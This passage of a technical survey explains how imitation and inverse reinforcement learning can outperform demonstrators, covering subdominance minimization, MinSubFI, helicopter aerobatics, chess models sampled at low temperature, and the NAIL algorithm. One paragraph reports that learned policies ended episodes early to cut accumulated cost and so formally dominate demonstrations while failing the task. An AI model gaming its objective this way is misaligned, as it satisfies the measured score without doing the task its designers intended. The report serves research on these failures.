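The learner cannot infer the limits from the recordings alone, because A and B could drive the same way in a funeral procession, where each falls short by 0.3 instead of 0.2. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's policy never uniquely determines both what the agent wants and how well it plans. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some wrong explanations that lead to very bad decisions are about as simple as the true one. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and a declared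 limit is one.

Other methods make different assumptions about the demonstrators. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) estimates each demonstrator's skill from the recordings, which requires a model of how demonstrators err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Like-Minded Teachers* assumes that each teacher optimizes a slight random variation on a shared linear reward. Matching the teachers' feature expectations is then approximately optimal for the shared reward, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

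If the limits are too loose, the true reward remains possible, but so do others. Suppose the limits for A and B on the motorway are 0.3 instead of 0.2. Any speed weight from 0.375 to 0.625 is then possible, which does no harm because C is the best driver throughout that range. But the procession's weights (−0.5, −0.5) are now possible too, and under them D is the best driver, so the learner again needs some other reason to prefer C.

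Limits that are too tight exclude the true reward. If both limits are 0.15, no weights remain possible, and the learner can tell that something is wrong. If someone wrongly declares A optimal and gives B a loose limit of 0.8, many weights remain possible, but A is the best driver under all of them. The learner then drives like A and scores 0.5 instead of 0.7, with no sign of a problem.

In the general method, one cannot tell from the constraints alone that the limits are too tight, because the constant reward satisfies even limits of zero. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring how well the constraints hold and how the learner performs in validation. Measuring that performance requires someone who can score the learner's behaviour.

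## Trying to beat every demonstration: subdominance minimization

A learner that does at least as well as a demonstrator on every feature is at least as good overall, whichever features the demonstrator cared about most. Such a learner doesn't need rankings or declared limits. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) aim to train a learner that matches or beats as many demonstrations as possible on every feature. Like Syed and Schapire, they assume that the designer knows whether more or less of each feature is better.

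### Why the average is a weak target

Feature matching, MWAL and maximum entropy use only the average of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations vary in quality, that average is a poor guide to the good ones. Suppose the motorway recordings include one from A, one from B and eight from D. The average falls from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.26, 0.26), and the score of a learner that matches it falls to 0.26. Syed and Schapire's learner still picks C, and its guaranteed advantage over the average rises from 0.3 to 0.44, but only because the average has got worse.

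An average also hides disagreement between demonstrators. If A cares only about speed and B only about clearance, each scores 0.9 by their own standard, while C scores 0.7 by either. Neither A nor B would switch to C, even though it beats the average demonstration under any shared weights.

Ziebart and colleagues therefore compare the learner with each demonstration separately. One policy Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature. A policy's superhuman percentile is the share of human demonstrations that it dominates, however good or bad the humans are. The table compares this standard with two weaker ones, using one recording each from A, B and D. The last column is explained below.

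| Policy | Better than the average on both features? | Higher value than each demonstrator, with weights (0.5, 0.5)? | Dominates | Subdominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Yes | D | 1.33 |
| Half A, half B | Yes | No | D | 2.00 |
| Match to the average, (0.4, 0.4) | No | No | D | 2.33 |
| A | No | No | Only itself | 2.83 |
| D | No | No | Only itself | 4.00 |

C beats the average on both features and has a higher value than any demonstrator, but it is slower than A and leaves less room than B, so it dominates only D. No policy dominates all three demonstrators, because that would take 0.9 on both features, a total of 1.8, and no achievable policy totals more than 1.4. Ziebart and colleagues point out in their conference slides that the set of policies that dominate every demonstration shrinks as demonstrations are added and can become empty.

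C's superhuman percentile is one third, and no achievable policy has a higher one, so a low percentile can be the best possible result. For comparison, Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023) note in *Superhuman Fairness* that at most 10% of people can strictly dominate 90% of people, and far fewer can if, in most pairs of people, each is better than the other on some measure.

### What dominance guarantees

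If μₖ(learner) ≥ μₖ(demonstrator) for every feature k, then multiplying each inequality by a weight wₖ ≥ 0 and adding them up gives w·μ(learner) ≥ w·μ(demonstrator). This holds for each demonstrator separately, so different demonstrators can have different weights. C is better than D whatever balance of speed and clearance D was aiming for.

This guarantee requires dominance. If the learner does worse than a demonstrator on even one feature, the demonstrator may have cared only about that feature. Guarantees about the average are easier to obtain because a gain against one demonstrator can offset a loss against another.

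### Subdominance

The superhuman percentile is a poor training objective. It changes in jumps, and in the table it doesn't distinguish C from a policy that merely matches the average. Ziebart and colleagues replace it with the subdominance, which measures how far the learner is from dominating a demonstration by a margin. They work with costs, where lower is better. For features where higher is better, the subdominance on feature k is

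max(0, αₖ(μₖ(demonstrator) − μₖ(learner)) + 1)

This hinge loss is zero when the learner leads by at least 1/αₖ and rises linearly with slope αₖ as the lead shrinks below that. The total for a demonstration is either the sum over features or the largest term, and the training objective averages these totals over the demonstrations.

The table sums subdominance across features and uses a slope of 5, which makes the margin 0.2. Driver C is 0.2 behind A on speed, which gives a subdominance of 5 × 0.2 + 1 = 2, and 0.6 ahead on clearance, which adds nothing. C's subdominance is also 2 against B, and it is 0 against D because C leads by 0.5 on both features. The average is 4/3, the lowest of any achievable policy.

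Without the margin, the sum is the most by which the learner could do worse than that demonstration if each weight could be anything from 0 to αₖ. This resembles Syed and Schapire's worst case, except that each demonstration has its own worst-case weights.

Ziebart and colleagues also show how their objective differs from matching. The distance between learner and demonstrator, measured as the sum of absolute feature differences with weights αₖ, equals the learner's overall advantage plus twice the subdominance without a margin. With weights of 1, C and A are 0.8 apart, C's advantage is 0.4, and the subdominance is 0.2. Minimizing the distance penalizes a learner for its advantage as well as its shortfalls, and minimizing subdominance removes the penalty on the advantage.

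### The 2022 algorithm

The algorithm looks for weights whose best policy has the lowest subdominance. It starts with some non-negative weights and slopes and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the best behaviour for the current weights, with a planning method or reinforcement learning.
2. For each feature, find the support demonstrations, which are those that the learner does not beat by more than the margin.
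3. Adjust the slope αₖ. Each support demonstration that the learner beats on feature k raises the slope, which narrows the margin, and each one that beats the learner lowers it.
4. For every support demonstration on feature k, multiply the weight wₖ by e to the power ηαₖ, where η is a small step size.

A feature therefore gains weight when many demonstrations are still hard to beat on it. On the motorway, suppose speed starts with 90% of the weight and the slopes stay at 5. A is then the best driver. On speed, the only support demonstration is A's own recording, because B and D are far slower. On clearance, all three recordings are support demonstrations. The clearance weight gets three increases for every one to the speed weight, until speed's share drops below three quarters and C becomes the best driver. C has one support demonstration on each feature (A on speed, B on clearance), so both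 weights grow at the same rate and the learner stays with C.

D is not a support demonstration for C, so a hundred more recordings of D would change nothing. Under maximum entropy, by contrast, D's recordings were enough to turn both learned weights negative. The name "support" comes from support vector machines, where only the examples near the boundary determine its position.

However, a demonstration can be hard to beat without being good. B drives very slowly with a very large gap ahead and scores no better than A, yet no achievable policy except B's own dominates it. A driver who parked on the verge would be even harder to beat on clearance. The algorithm discounts demonstrations that are poor on every feature, but one that is extreme on a single feature keeps its influence, even if nobody would want to copy it.

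### From the recordings to new demonstrations

A learner that dominates its training demonstrations may not dominate new ones from the same people. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, averaged over possible training sets, it dominates a new demonstration with probability at least

1 − (number of support demonstrations) / (number of demonstrations)

For example, 30 support demonstrations out of 200 give a bound of 85%. The proof considers what happens when one demonstration is removed and the learner is retrained, then tested on the removed demonstration. Removing a demonstration that is not a support leaves the learner unchanged, so it still dominates that demonstration. The learner can therefore fail only on support demonstrations, which means the failure rate is at most their share of the total. This kind of test gives an almost unbiased estimate of performance on new data.

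The bound is useful only with many demonstrations. In the motorway example with a margin of 0.2, A and B are supports, so the bound is one third. If the algorithm also chooses the slopes, the margin grows to 0.5 and D falls exactly on its edge. D then counts as a support too, and the bound drops to zero.

Two later papers add conditions. Shah and colleagues require the achievable feature totals to form a convex set, so that training cannot settle in a separate local optimum after a demonstration is removed. In *Superhuman Fairness*, Memarrast and colleagues extend the bound to learners that randomize, but must count every demonstration that is a support for anything the learner might do. A learner that randomizes widely could therefore have a bound close to zero.

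### Moving a cursor

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on moving a computer cursor to a circular target. Twenty people without motor impairments each performed 300 pointing tasks, with targets of 10, 20 or 40 pixels in radius placed at least 200 pixels away. The researchers used a random 200 tasks for training and the other 100 for testing. The six cost features are the total squared distance from the target, total squared velocity and total squared acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and across it. The main trade-off is between arriving quickly and moving gently.

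| Learner | Held-out demonstrations dominated |
|---|---|
| Subdominance | 78% |
| Maximum entropy | 50% |
| Maximum entropy, after removing slow training demonstrations | up to 72% |

Both learners planned the best path under their learned weights, so the difference comes from the weights. Recordings of a few people who took very long or roundabout routes strongly affected the maximum entropy weights. The subdominance learner dominated those recordings easily and learned its weights from the better ones. For 78% of the test demonstrations, no non-negative weights on the six features would make the person's movement better than this learner's.

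Removing the slowest training demonstrations helped maximum entropy, and the first few removals helped most. The same removals gradually made the subdominance learner worse, because they also took out supports that resembled the test data. Maximum entropy was ahead once 70% or more of the demonstrations had been removed. When Ziebart and colleagues cleaned the test data in the same way, the subdominance learner stayed ahead at every level of removal.

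They also compared weights learned from a single task with weights learned from all 200. Using a single task made behaviour 1.03% worse on average for the subdominance learner and 3.68% worse for maximum entropy, so the subdominance learner was less sensitive to which task it was trained on.

The comparison favours subdominance in one respect, because the subdominance learner trained on an objective closely tied to the test measure and maximum entropy did not. "Superhuman" is also a weaker claim than it seems, because a computed path has no hand tremor and so has an advantage on features that penalize jerky movement. But maximum entropy had the same advantage and dominated only half of the demonstrations.

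### MinSubFI: training the policy directly

The 2022 algorithm has to solve a planning problem for every new set of weights, and it can only produce behaviour that is optimal for some weights. Memarrast and colleagues removed both restrictions by adjusting the decision-maker directly to reduce subdominance. They applied this to classifiers that predict income or reoffending, judged by their error rate and three measures of unfairness between groups. The classifiers dominated between 96% and 100% of the reference decisions, which came from other algorithms rather than people. Each of those algorithms had learned from only half of the training data.

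Shah and colleagues extended direct training to control tasks with MinSubFI (minimally subdominant focused imitation). The policy performs the task, the program calculates that run's subdominance against the demonstrations, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats lower subdominance as higher reward. A variant compares short stretches of behaviour, so the policy can learn from a good stretch of an otherwise poor demonstration.

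They justify the objective with Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, the idea that people facing hard decisions settle for something acceptable instead of searching for the best. Suppose a demonstrator accepts any run whose cost is below some threshold. The demonstration met that threshold, and a run that dominates it has no higher cost under the demonstrator's weights, so that run is acceptable too. Learning doesn't require knowing the weights or the threshold, and both can change from one demonstration to the next as the demonstrator tires or gains skill.

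The experiments used 100 demonstrations per task from a deliberately mediocre trained agent, and another set from non-experts playing a lunar landing game with an Xbox controller. The table gives true scores. The column for chosen features shows the main version of MinSubFI, which trains in the environment. The "learned features" are three features that a network derived from demonstrations labelled acceptable or not acceptable.

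| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | MinSubFI, chosen features | MinSubFI, learned features | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 116 | 194 | 198 | 200 | 200 (GAIL) |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | 268 | −269 | 256 (GAIL) |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 1,470 | 1,373 | 2,657 (T-REX with chosen features) |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,591 | 1,463 | 1,595 (GAIL) |
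| Walker2d | 891 | 4,293 | 1,688 | 2,592 | 526 (behaviour cloning) |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 303 | 193 | −487 | −75 (behaviour cloning) |

With chosen features, MinSubFI is the only method in the comparison that beats the average demonstration on every task. It beats the best demonstration only on Cartpole and HalfCheetah. The best demonstration is hard to beat because a single lucky run sets its score, while the learner's score is an average. T-REX scores much higher on Hopper. The result with human players is less reliable than it looks, since the other four versions of MinSubFI scored between −487 and 6 on that task.

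When Shah and colleagues removed the best demonstrations, MinSubFI's scores generally held up better than T-REX's, except on HalfCheetah, where T-REX did exceptionally well.

### High dominance, low scores

Shah and colleagues also measured how often each learner dominates a held-out demonstration, relative to how often a randomly chosen demonstration does. MinSubFI with chosen features scored between 1.03 and 2.64 on this measure, so it always did better than a random demonstration, though only barely on the lunar lander. GAIL scored 6.40 on Hopper and behaviour cloning scored 8.73 on Walker2d, both far above MinSubFI, but both had lower true scores than the average demonstration.

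The contrast is even sharper in the lunar lander, where MinSubFI with learned features had the highest dominance rate of any method, 2.24, but a true score of −269. It failed at the task even though it was better than many demonstrations on position, speed and angle.

An appendix to the paper describes a mechanism that could explain such cases. The features are costs that add up over time, so a run that ends early accumulates less cost. In its example, every state costs 10 until the agent succeeds. A demonstration that succeeds after four such states costs 40, but a run that fails after three costs only 30, so the failed run dominates the successful demonstration. Shah and colleagues observed policies that learned to end episodes early in this way, mostly when training started from a random policy. To correct for this, they add a fixed cost for every missing step of a short run. The underlying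 problem is that none of the features records whether the agent succeeded.

C also no longer dominates D on the motorway once smoothness counts, and D is the better driver if smoothness has more than five ninths of the weight and the other measures share the rest equally. Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier is "oblivious" to any kind of fairness outside its list of measures.

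A longer list of features makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to obtain. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) calculate how often one of two randomly chosen solutions dominates the other. If the m objectives are independent, the probability is 1/2^(m−1), which is 50% for two objectives, 3% for six and about one in 500,000 for twenty. Positive correlation between objectives raises the probability. This helps explain how the cursor learner could dominate 78% of demonstrations on six features, since a path with lower squared velocity often also has lower squared acceleration.

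As with MWAL, the guarantee also depends on correct signs. In the funeral procession, D dominates C.

If the designer is unsure of the signs and lists each feature with its negation, this again pushes the learner towards matching, but it cannot match several different demonstrations at once. With no margin and equal slopes, the subdominance becomes the sum of the absolute differences from the demonstrations. The median on each feature, not the mean, minimizes this sum. For A, B and D, the median is 0.2 on both speed and clearance, so the learner would drive exactly like D.

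## Averaging out demonstrators' errors: chess players and helicopter pilots

On the motorway, the median of the three demonstrators was the worst driver. Combining demonstrations works much better when all the demonstrators attempt the same thing but make different mistakes, because the mistakes can cancel out. The learner may then outperform every demonstrator, even without a list of features or an inferred reward.

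### One intended flight behind several flawed ones

Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) used this idea in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* to teach aerobatics to a remote-controlled helicopter. An expert pilot flew each manoeuvre several times, never perfectly. Coates and colleagues assumed that the pilot had one ideal flight path in mind and that each recording was a noisy copy of it.

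A plain average of the recordings does not recover this path. The pilot's timing varies, so five seconds into a flip one recording may show the helicopter upside down and another the right way up. Averaging real flights can also produce one that no helicopter could perform. The algorithm therefore alternates between two steps. It stretches each recording in time to line up with the current estimate of the ideal path, then finds the path that best fits all the aligned recordings while staying roughly consistent with the helicopter's dynamics.

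Some errors last too long for this model to treat them as random noise. During a flip, for example, the helicopter tends to drift from its starting point, so the algorithm gives each recording its own slowly changing offset. It also accepts advice that a coach would give a novice, such as keeping the helicopter in one place during a flip. A controller then steers the helicopter along the inferred path.

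Coates and colleagues report that the helicopter flew better than the pilot's demonstrations in every case, although they support this with plots and videos rather than a common score. In the "tic-toc", the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Hand-written target paths had failed repeatedly, but the helicopter flew the inferred path on the first attempt. For rolls on the spot, the standard deviation of the helicopter's position fell from about 4.6 metres with an earlier controller, which followed a hand-written path, to 2.3 metres.

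Part of the improvement comes from the advice and from a controller that flies very consistently. The clearest evidence for averaging is that the inferred loops were rounder than the pilot's, even though nobody had specified that loops should be round. If the pilot had flattened every loop at the same point, averaging would not have removed the error.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later extended the method to "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre. The helicopter learned it from demonstrations of flips on the spot, and none of the demonstrations included a chaos.

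### Why the average expert cannot beat the best one

A language model learns by predicting what a person will write next, and a similar model can learn chess by predicting a player's next move. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask when such a model can outperform every person it learned from.

In their theory, the model receives an input x, such as a chess position, and gives a probability f(y|x) to each possible output y, such as a move. There are k experts, each equally likely to have produced any given training example. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, standard training makes the model's probabilities equal to the experts' average:

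f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

The expected reward for an input is the sum over outputs of f(y|x) times the reward for y, which is linear in the probabilities. Averaging over inputs keeps it linear, so

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

This is Proposition 1, which applies the corner argument to a single decision, with output probabilities in place of feature expectations. A model that imitates its experts perfectly gets exactly their average score.

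### Low temperature as a vote

Nobody has to use the model's probabilities as they stand. Most generative models have a setting called the temperature, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ falls towards zero, the model picks its most probable output almost every time. (Zhang and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, but it has the same limit.)

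Suppose two chess players face a position with one good move, worth 1, and two tempting blunders, worth 0:

| Who chooses | Good move | Blunder X | Blunder Y | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Player 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model, τ = 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Model, τ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Each player blunders more than half the time, but they favour different blunders, so the good move is the most common when their play is averaged. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts. In this example, each player splits a vote between two moves, and the good move wins with 40% of the total. Lowering the temperature of a model trained only on Player 1 would make it play worse, because that player's most common move is a blunder.

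Proposition 2 states that a model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if its most probable outputs do. Zhang and colleagues then give two cases in which those outputs beat the best expert.

In one case, a single noisy expert chooses a move at random with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best move. With 20 legal moves and ρ = 0.9, the best move has probability 0.145 and every other move has probability 0.045. This expert usually plays badly, yet a model trained on enough of its games plays perfectly at a low temperature. One expert is enough because it makes different errors on different occasions.

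The other case has several experts, each of whom plays perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all others. With ten such experts and 20 moves, one expert plays the best move in each position and the other nine choose at random. The average probabilities are again 0.145 for the best move and 0.045 for each other move, so a low temperature again produces perfect play. The model outperforms all ten experts if the test includes at least two kinds of position.

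### Chess models trained on weaker players

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on human games drawn from a pool of about a billion on the website Lichess. Each model's training games came only from players rated at most 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the games as text, one character at a time, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The models then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

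At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but at a temperature of 1 they did not significantly exceed their limits. The model limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit at any temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. Over 100 games by the model limited to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average across positions. In some positions, it rose by more than five percentage points. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

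Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' games are less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a noisy version of one rated 1500, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves were most varied in the games limited to 1000 and least varied in those limited to 1500.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. It consists of three datasets, and the common positions come mainly from openings and endgames. Players can also vary their moves without making errors, since many openings are about equally good. Models of this size, playing from text alone, may also be unable to get much beyond a rating of 1500, whatever they learn from.

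Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the role of varied errors more directly. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and created artificial experts who each knew a fixed share of them and had random false beliefs about the rest, independent of the other experts' errors. They trained the language model GPT-2 on text by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

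### When most demonstrators make the same mistake

Low-temperature sampling acts like a majority vote, so it makes errors more frequent when most players share them. If 60% of players make the same blunder and 40% find the good move, a model that imitates them plays the good move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost never at a very low temperature.

Such positions are easy to find in chess. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used Maia-2, a model that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They collected more than a million positions in which its top prediction was a blunder for the weakest players and the best move for strong players. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points compared with the best move. If Maia-2 predicts weak players accurately, a vote among them would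 choose the blunder in all of these positions. The researchers selected the positions for this property, so the number doesn't show how common they are in ordinary play.

They also used the best moves as labels to retrain only the model's last layer, which converts its internal description of a position into a choice of move. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So even when the model was imitating a weak player, its description of the position contained enough information for much better play. But the improvement required someone to identify the best moves, and Maia-2 had also trained on strong players' games. A model trained only on weak players' games might not describe positions as usefully.

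Other information can also expose a shared error. Pan and colleagues used demonstrators who rarely behaved optimally, so a vote among them would mostly have followed the suboptimal behaviour they shared. Their method avoided this by comparing the demonstrators and asking an expert about a few examples. On a simulated four-legged robot, the demonstrations averaged a score of 1,816, direct copying scored 1,473, and their learner scored 5,932.

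Demonstrators may also differ because they want different things. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) considers experts who make different optimal trade-offs between several objectives, and warns that a single policy fitted to all of them may not serve any coherent goal. If one demonstrator wants speed and another wants clearance, their disagreement is not an error that a vote on each decision could remove.

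### Experts who answer different questions

Proposition 1 assumes that every expert is equally likely to have produced any given training example. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption, and the average can then beat the best expert, even at a temperature of 1.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 10% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptography questions, both score 50%. If each wrote half of the training text on both subjects, a perfect imitator would also score 50%. But people tend to write about what they know. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text and the cryptographer wrote 80% of the cryptography text, the imitator would answer 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of questions correctly in both subjects.

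For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both in this way requires

E[(rₓ(a) − rₓ(b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where rₓ(a) is expert a's expected reward on input x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a training example with that input comes from a. On average, then, the better expert on a question must also be the one who writes about it more. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at everything and also wrote more about everything, the expression would be positive, but no mixture could beat the lawyer.

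The imitator in this example is still no more accurate than its training text, in which 74% of the answers are also correct. It beats the lawyer and the cryptographer because half of the test questions are outside each expert's subject.

In the experiment with fictional facts, a model reached near-perfect accuracy when trained on text from many experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided they wrote mostly about what they knew.

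Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two facts known by different experts. A language model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rephrasing the training text in various ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%, because the model then had to answer only questions that some expert could answer. A vote among the experts could not produce the answers to the original questions, because no expert would have given them. The model has to learn how facts combine from examples in which one expert knew both.

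### Two moves that must both be right

Both the limit in Proposition 1 and the voting results concern single decisions. In a chess game or a flight, each decision also affects which situations come next.

Suppose a task takes two moves and gives a reward of 1 only if both are right. Expert 1 always gets only the first move right, and Expert 2 always gets only the second right.

| Who acts | First move right | Second move right, after a right first move | Score |
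|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Always | Never | 0 |
| Expert 2 | Never | Would be, but never gets there | 0 |
| Average of the experts' choices in every state | Half the time | Half the time | 1/4 |
| Clone of the recordings | Half the time | Never | 0 |

The learner in the third row has access to what each expert would do in every state, including states the expert never reaches. At each move, it follows each expert's choice with probability one half, so it makes both right moves a quarter of the time and beats both experts without lowering the temperature. By Proposition 1, this can't happen with a single decision. The proposition doesn't extend to two decisions because value over several steps is not linear in a policy's action probabilities, as with the coin-flipping driver at the obstacle.

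A learner that clones the recordings does worse. Only Expert 1 gets the first move right, so every recording that starts with the right move continues with a mistake, which the clone copies. After a wrong first move, the clone copies Expert 2's right second move, which no longer helps. The clone reproduces the experts' average occupancy measure, so it gets their average score of zero. Lowering the temperature after a right first move changes nothing, because the mistake is the only continuation in the recordings.

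Voting runs into the same problem in longer tasks. Suppose ten moves must all be right, and each of ten experts always errs at a different one. If all ten experts could vote in every state, the right move would always win by nine to one. But a learner that has only recordings loses a voter at every move, because an expert who errs leaves the path of right moves. At the ninth move, only two experts remain, and they disagree. At the tenth, the only remaining expert errs.

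The chess models also learned from recordings, so they could have lost voters in this way. But nearly every position after about move 15 is new, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a neural network has to generalize from similar positions rather than learn about each one separately. In the two-move task, a network that treated both second-move states as the same would be trained equally often on Expert 1's wrong move and Expert 2's right one, and would score a quarter. Generalizing helps here because the right move is the same in both states, but it would do harm if the right moves were different.

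### Noisy experts over many steps

If experts err at random rather than always at the same point, some recordings contain no mistakes, and enough recordings would reveal the right move in every state. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate how many recordings a learner may need.

Their expert follows a good policy, except that at each step, with probability η, it takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. The learner tries to match the good policy without the noise. The probability that a recording of H steps contains no noise is (1 − η)^H. With η = 0.2, this is about one in 1,000 for 31 steps and one in five billion for 100.

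Sriraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of recordings a learner needs grows at the same exponential rate. This holds even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution, and even if the good policy is deterministic. This lower bound is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result for a noisy expert, which concerns a single decision and assumes unlimited data.

The learner can avoid this exponential growth by acting for itself and asking the noisy expert what it would do in each state the learner reaches. The expert's errors then affect only its answers, not which states come next, so a mistake early on doesn't spoil the rest of the episode. Sriraman and colleagues give an algorithm, NAIL, for which a sufficient number of rounds is proportional to

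H² · log|Π| / ((1 − η)²ε²)

where Π is the set of candidate policies and ε is the permitted distance from the good policy's behaviour. For 100 steps and η = 0.2, the part that depends on H and η is about 16,000. The corresponding factor for recordings is almost eight billion, although the number of recordings grows only with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

This version of NAIL needs to know the noise distribution. For a deterministic good policy, a variant called NAILGUN works without that knowledge if

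α(1 + ρ) < 1

where α is an upper limit on η, and ρ is the largest probability that the noise gives to any one action. The number of rounds it needs does not depend on the length of the task.

The condition ensures that the right action is always the most common one, so a vote would pick it. The noisy expert takes the right action with probability at least 1 − α and any particular wrong action with probability at most αρ. If the errors are scattered evenly over 20 actions, ρ is 0.05 and the expert can follow the noise up to 95% of the time. If the errors are shared, meaning that the noise always picks the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and the expert must follow the noise less than half the time.

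To test the theory, Sriraman and colleagues trained small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of an error at each token (a piece of text) and wrote only random tokens after its first error. Two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Copying the expert's recorded answers taught the model nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. Standard on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a larger one gives feedback on each token, did no better. It differs from NAIL in how the small model writes its answers. The standard method samples them at random, while NAIL has the model always write its most probable token. Random sampling can lead the model into wrong answers on which the expert's feedback is less useful.

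In a test on school mathematics problems, the teacher was a language model that answered about 60% correctly at a temperature of 1. The test set its temperature to 4, at which it answered none correctly. One version of NAIL still trained a smaller model to solve some of the problems, while copying and standard distillation produced models that solved none. Raising the temperature makes a model's choices more random but doesn't change which token is most probable, so the teacher's feedback still contained information about the better answers it would give at a lower temperature.
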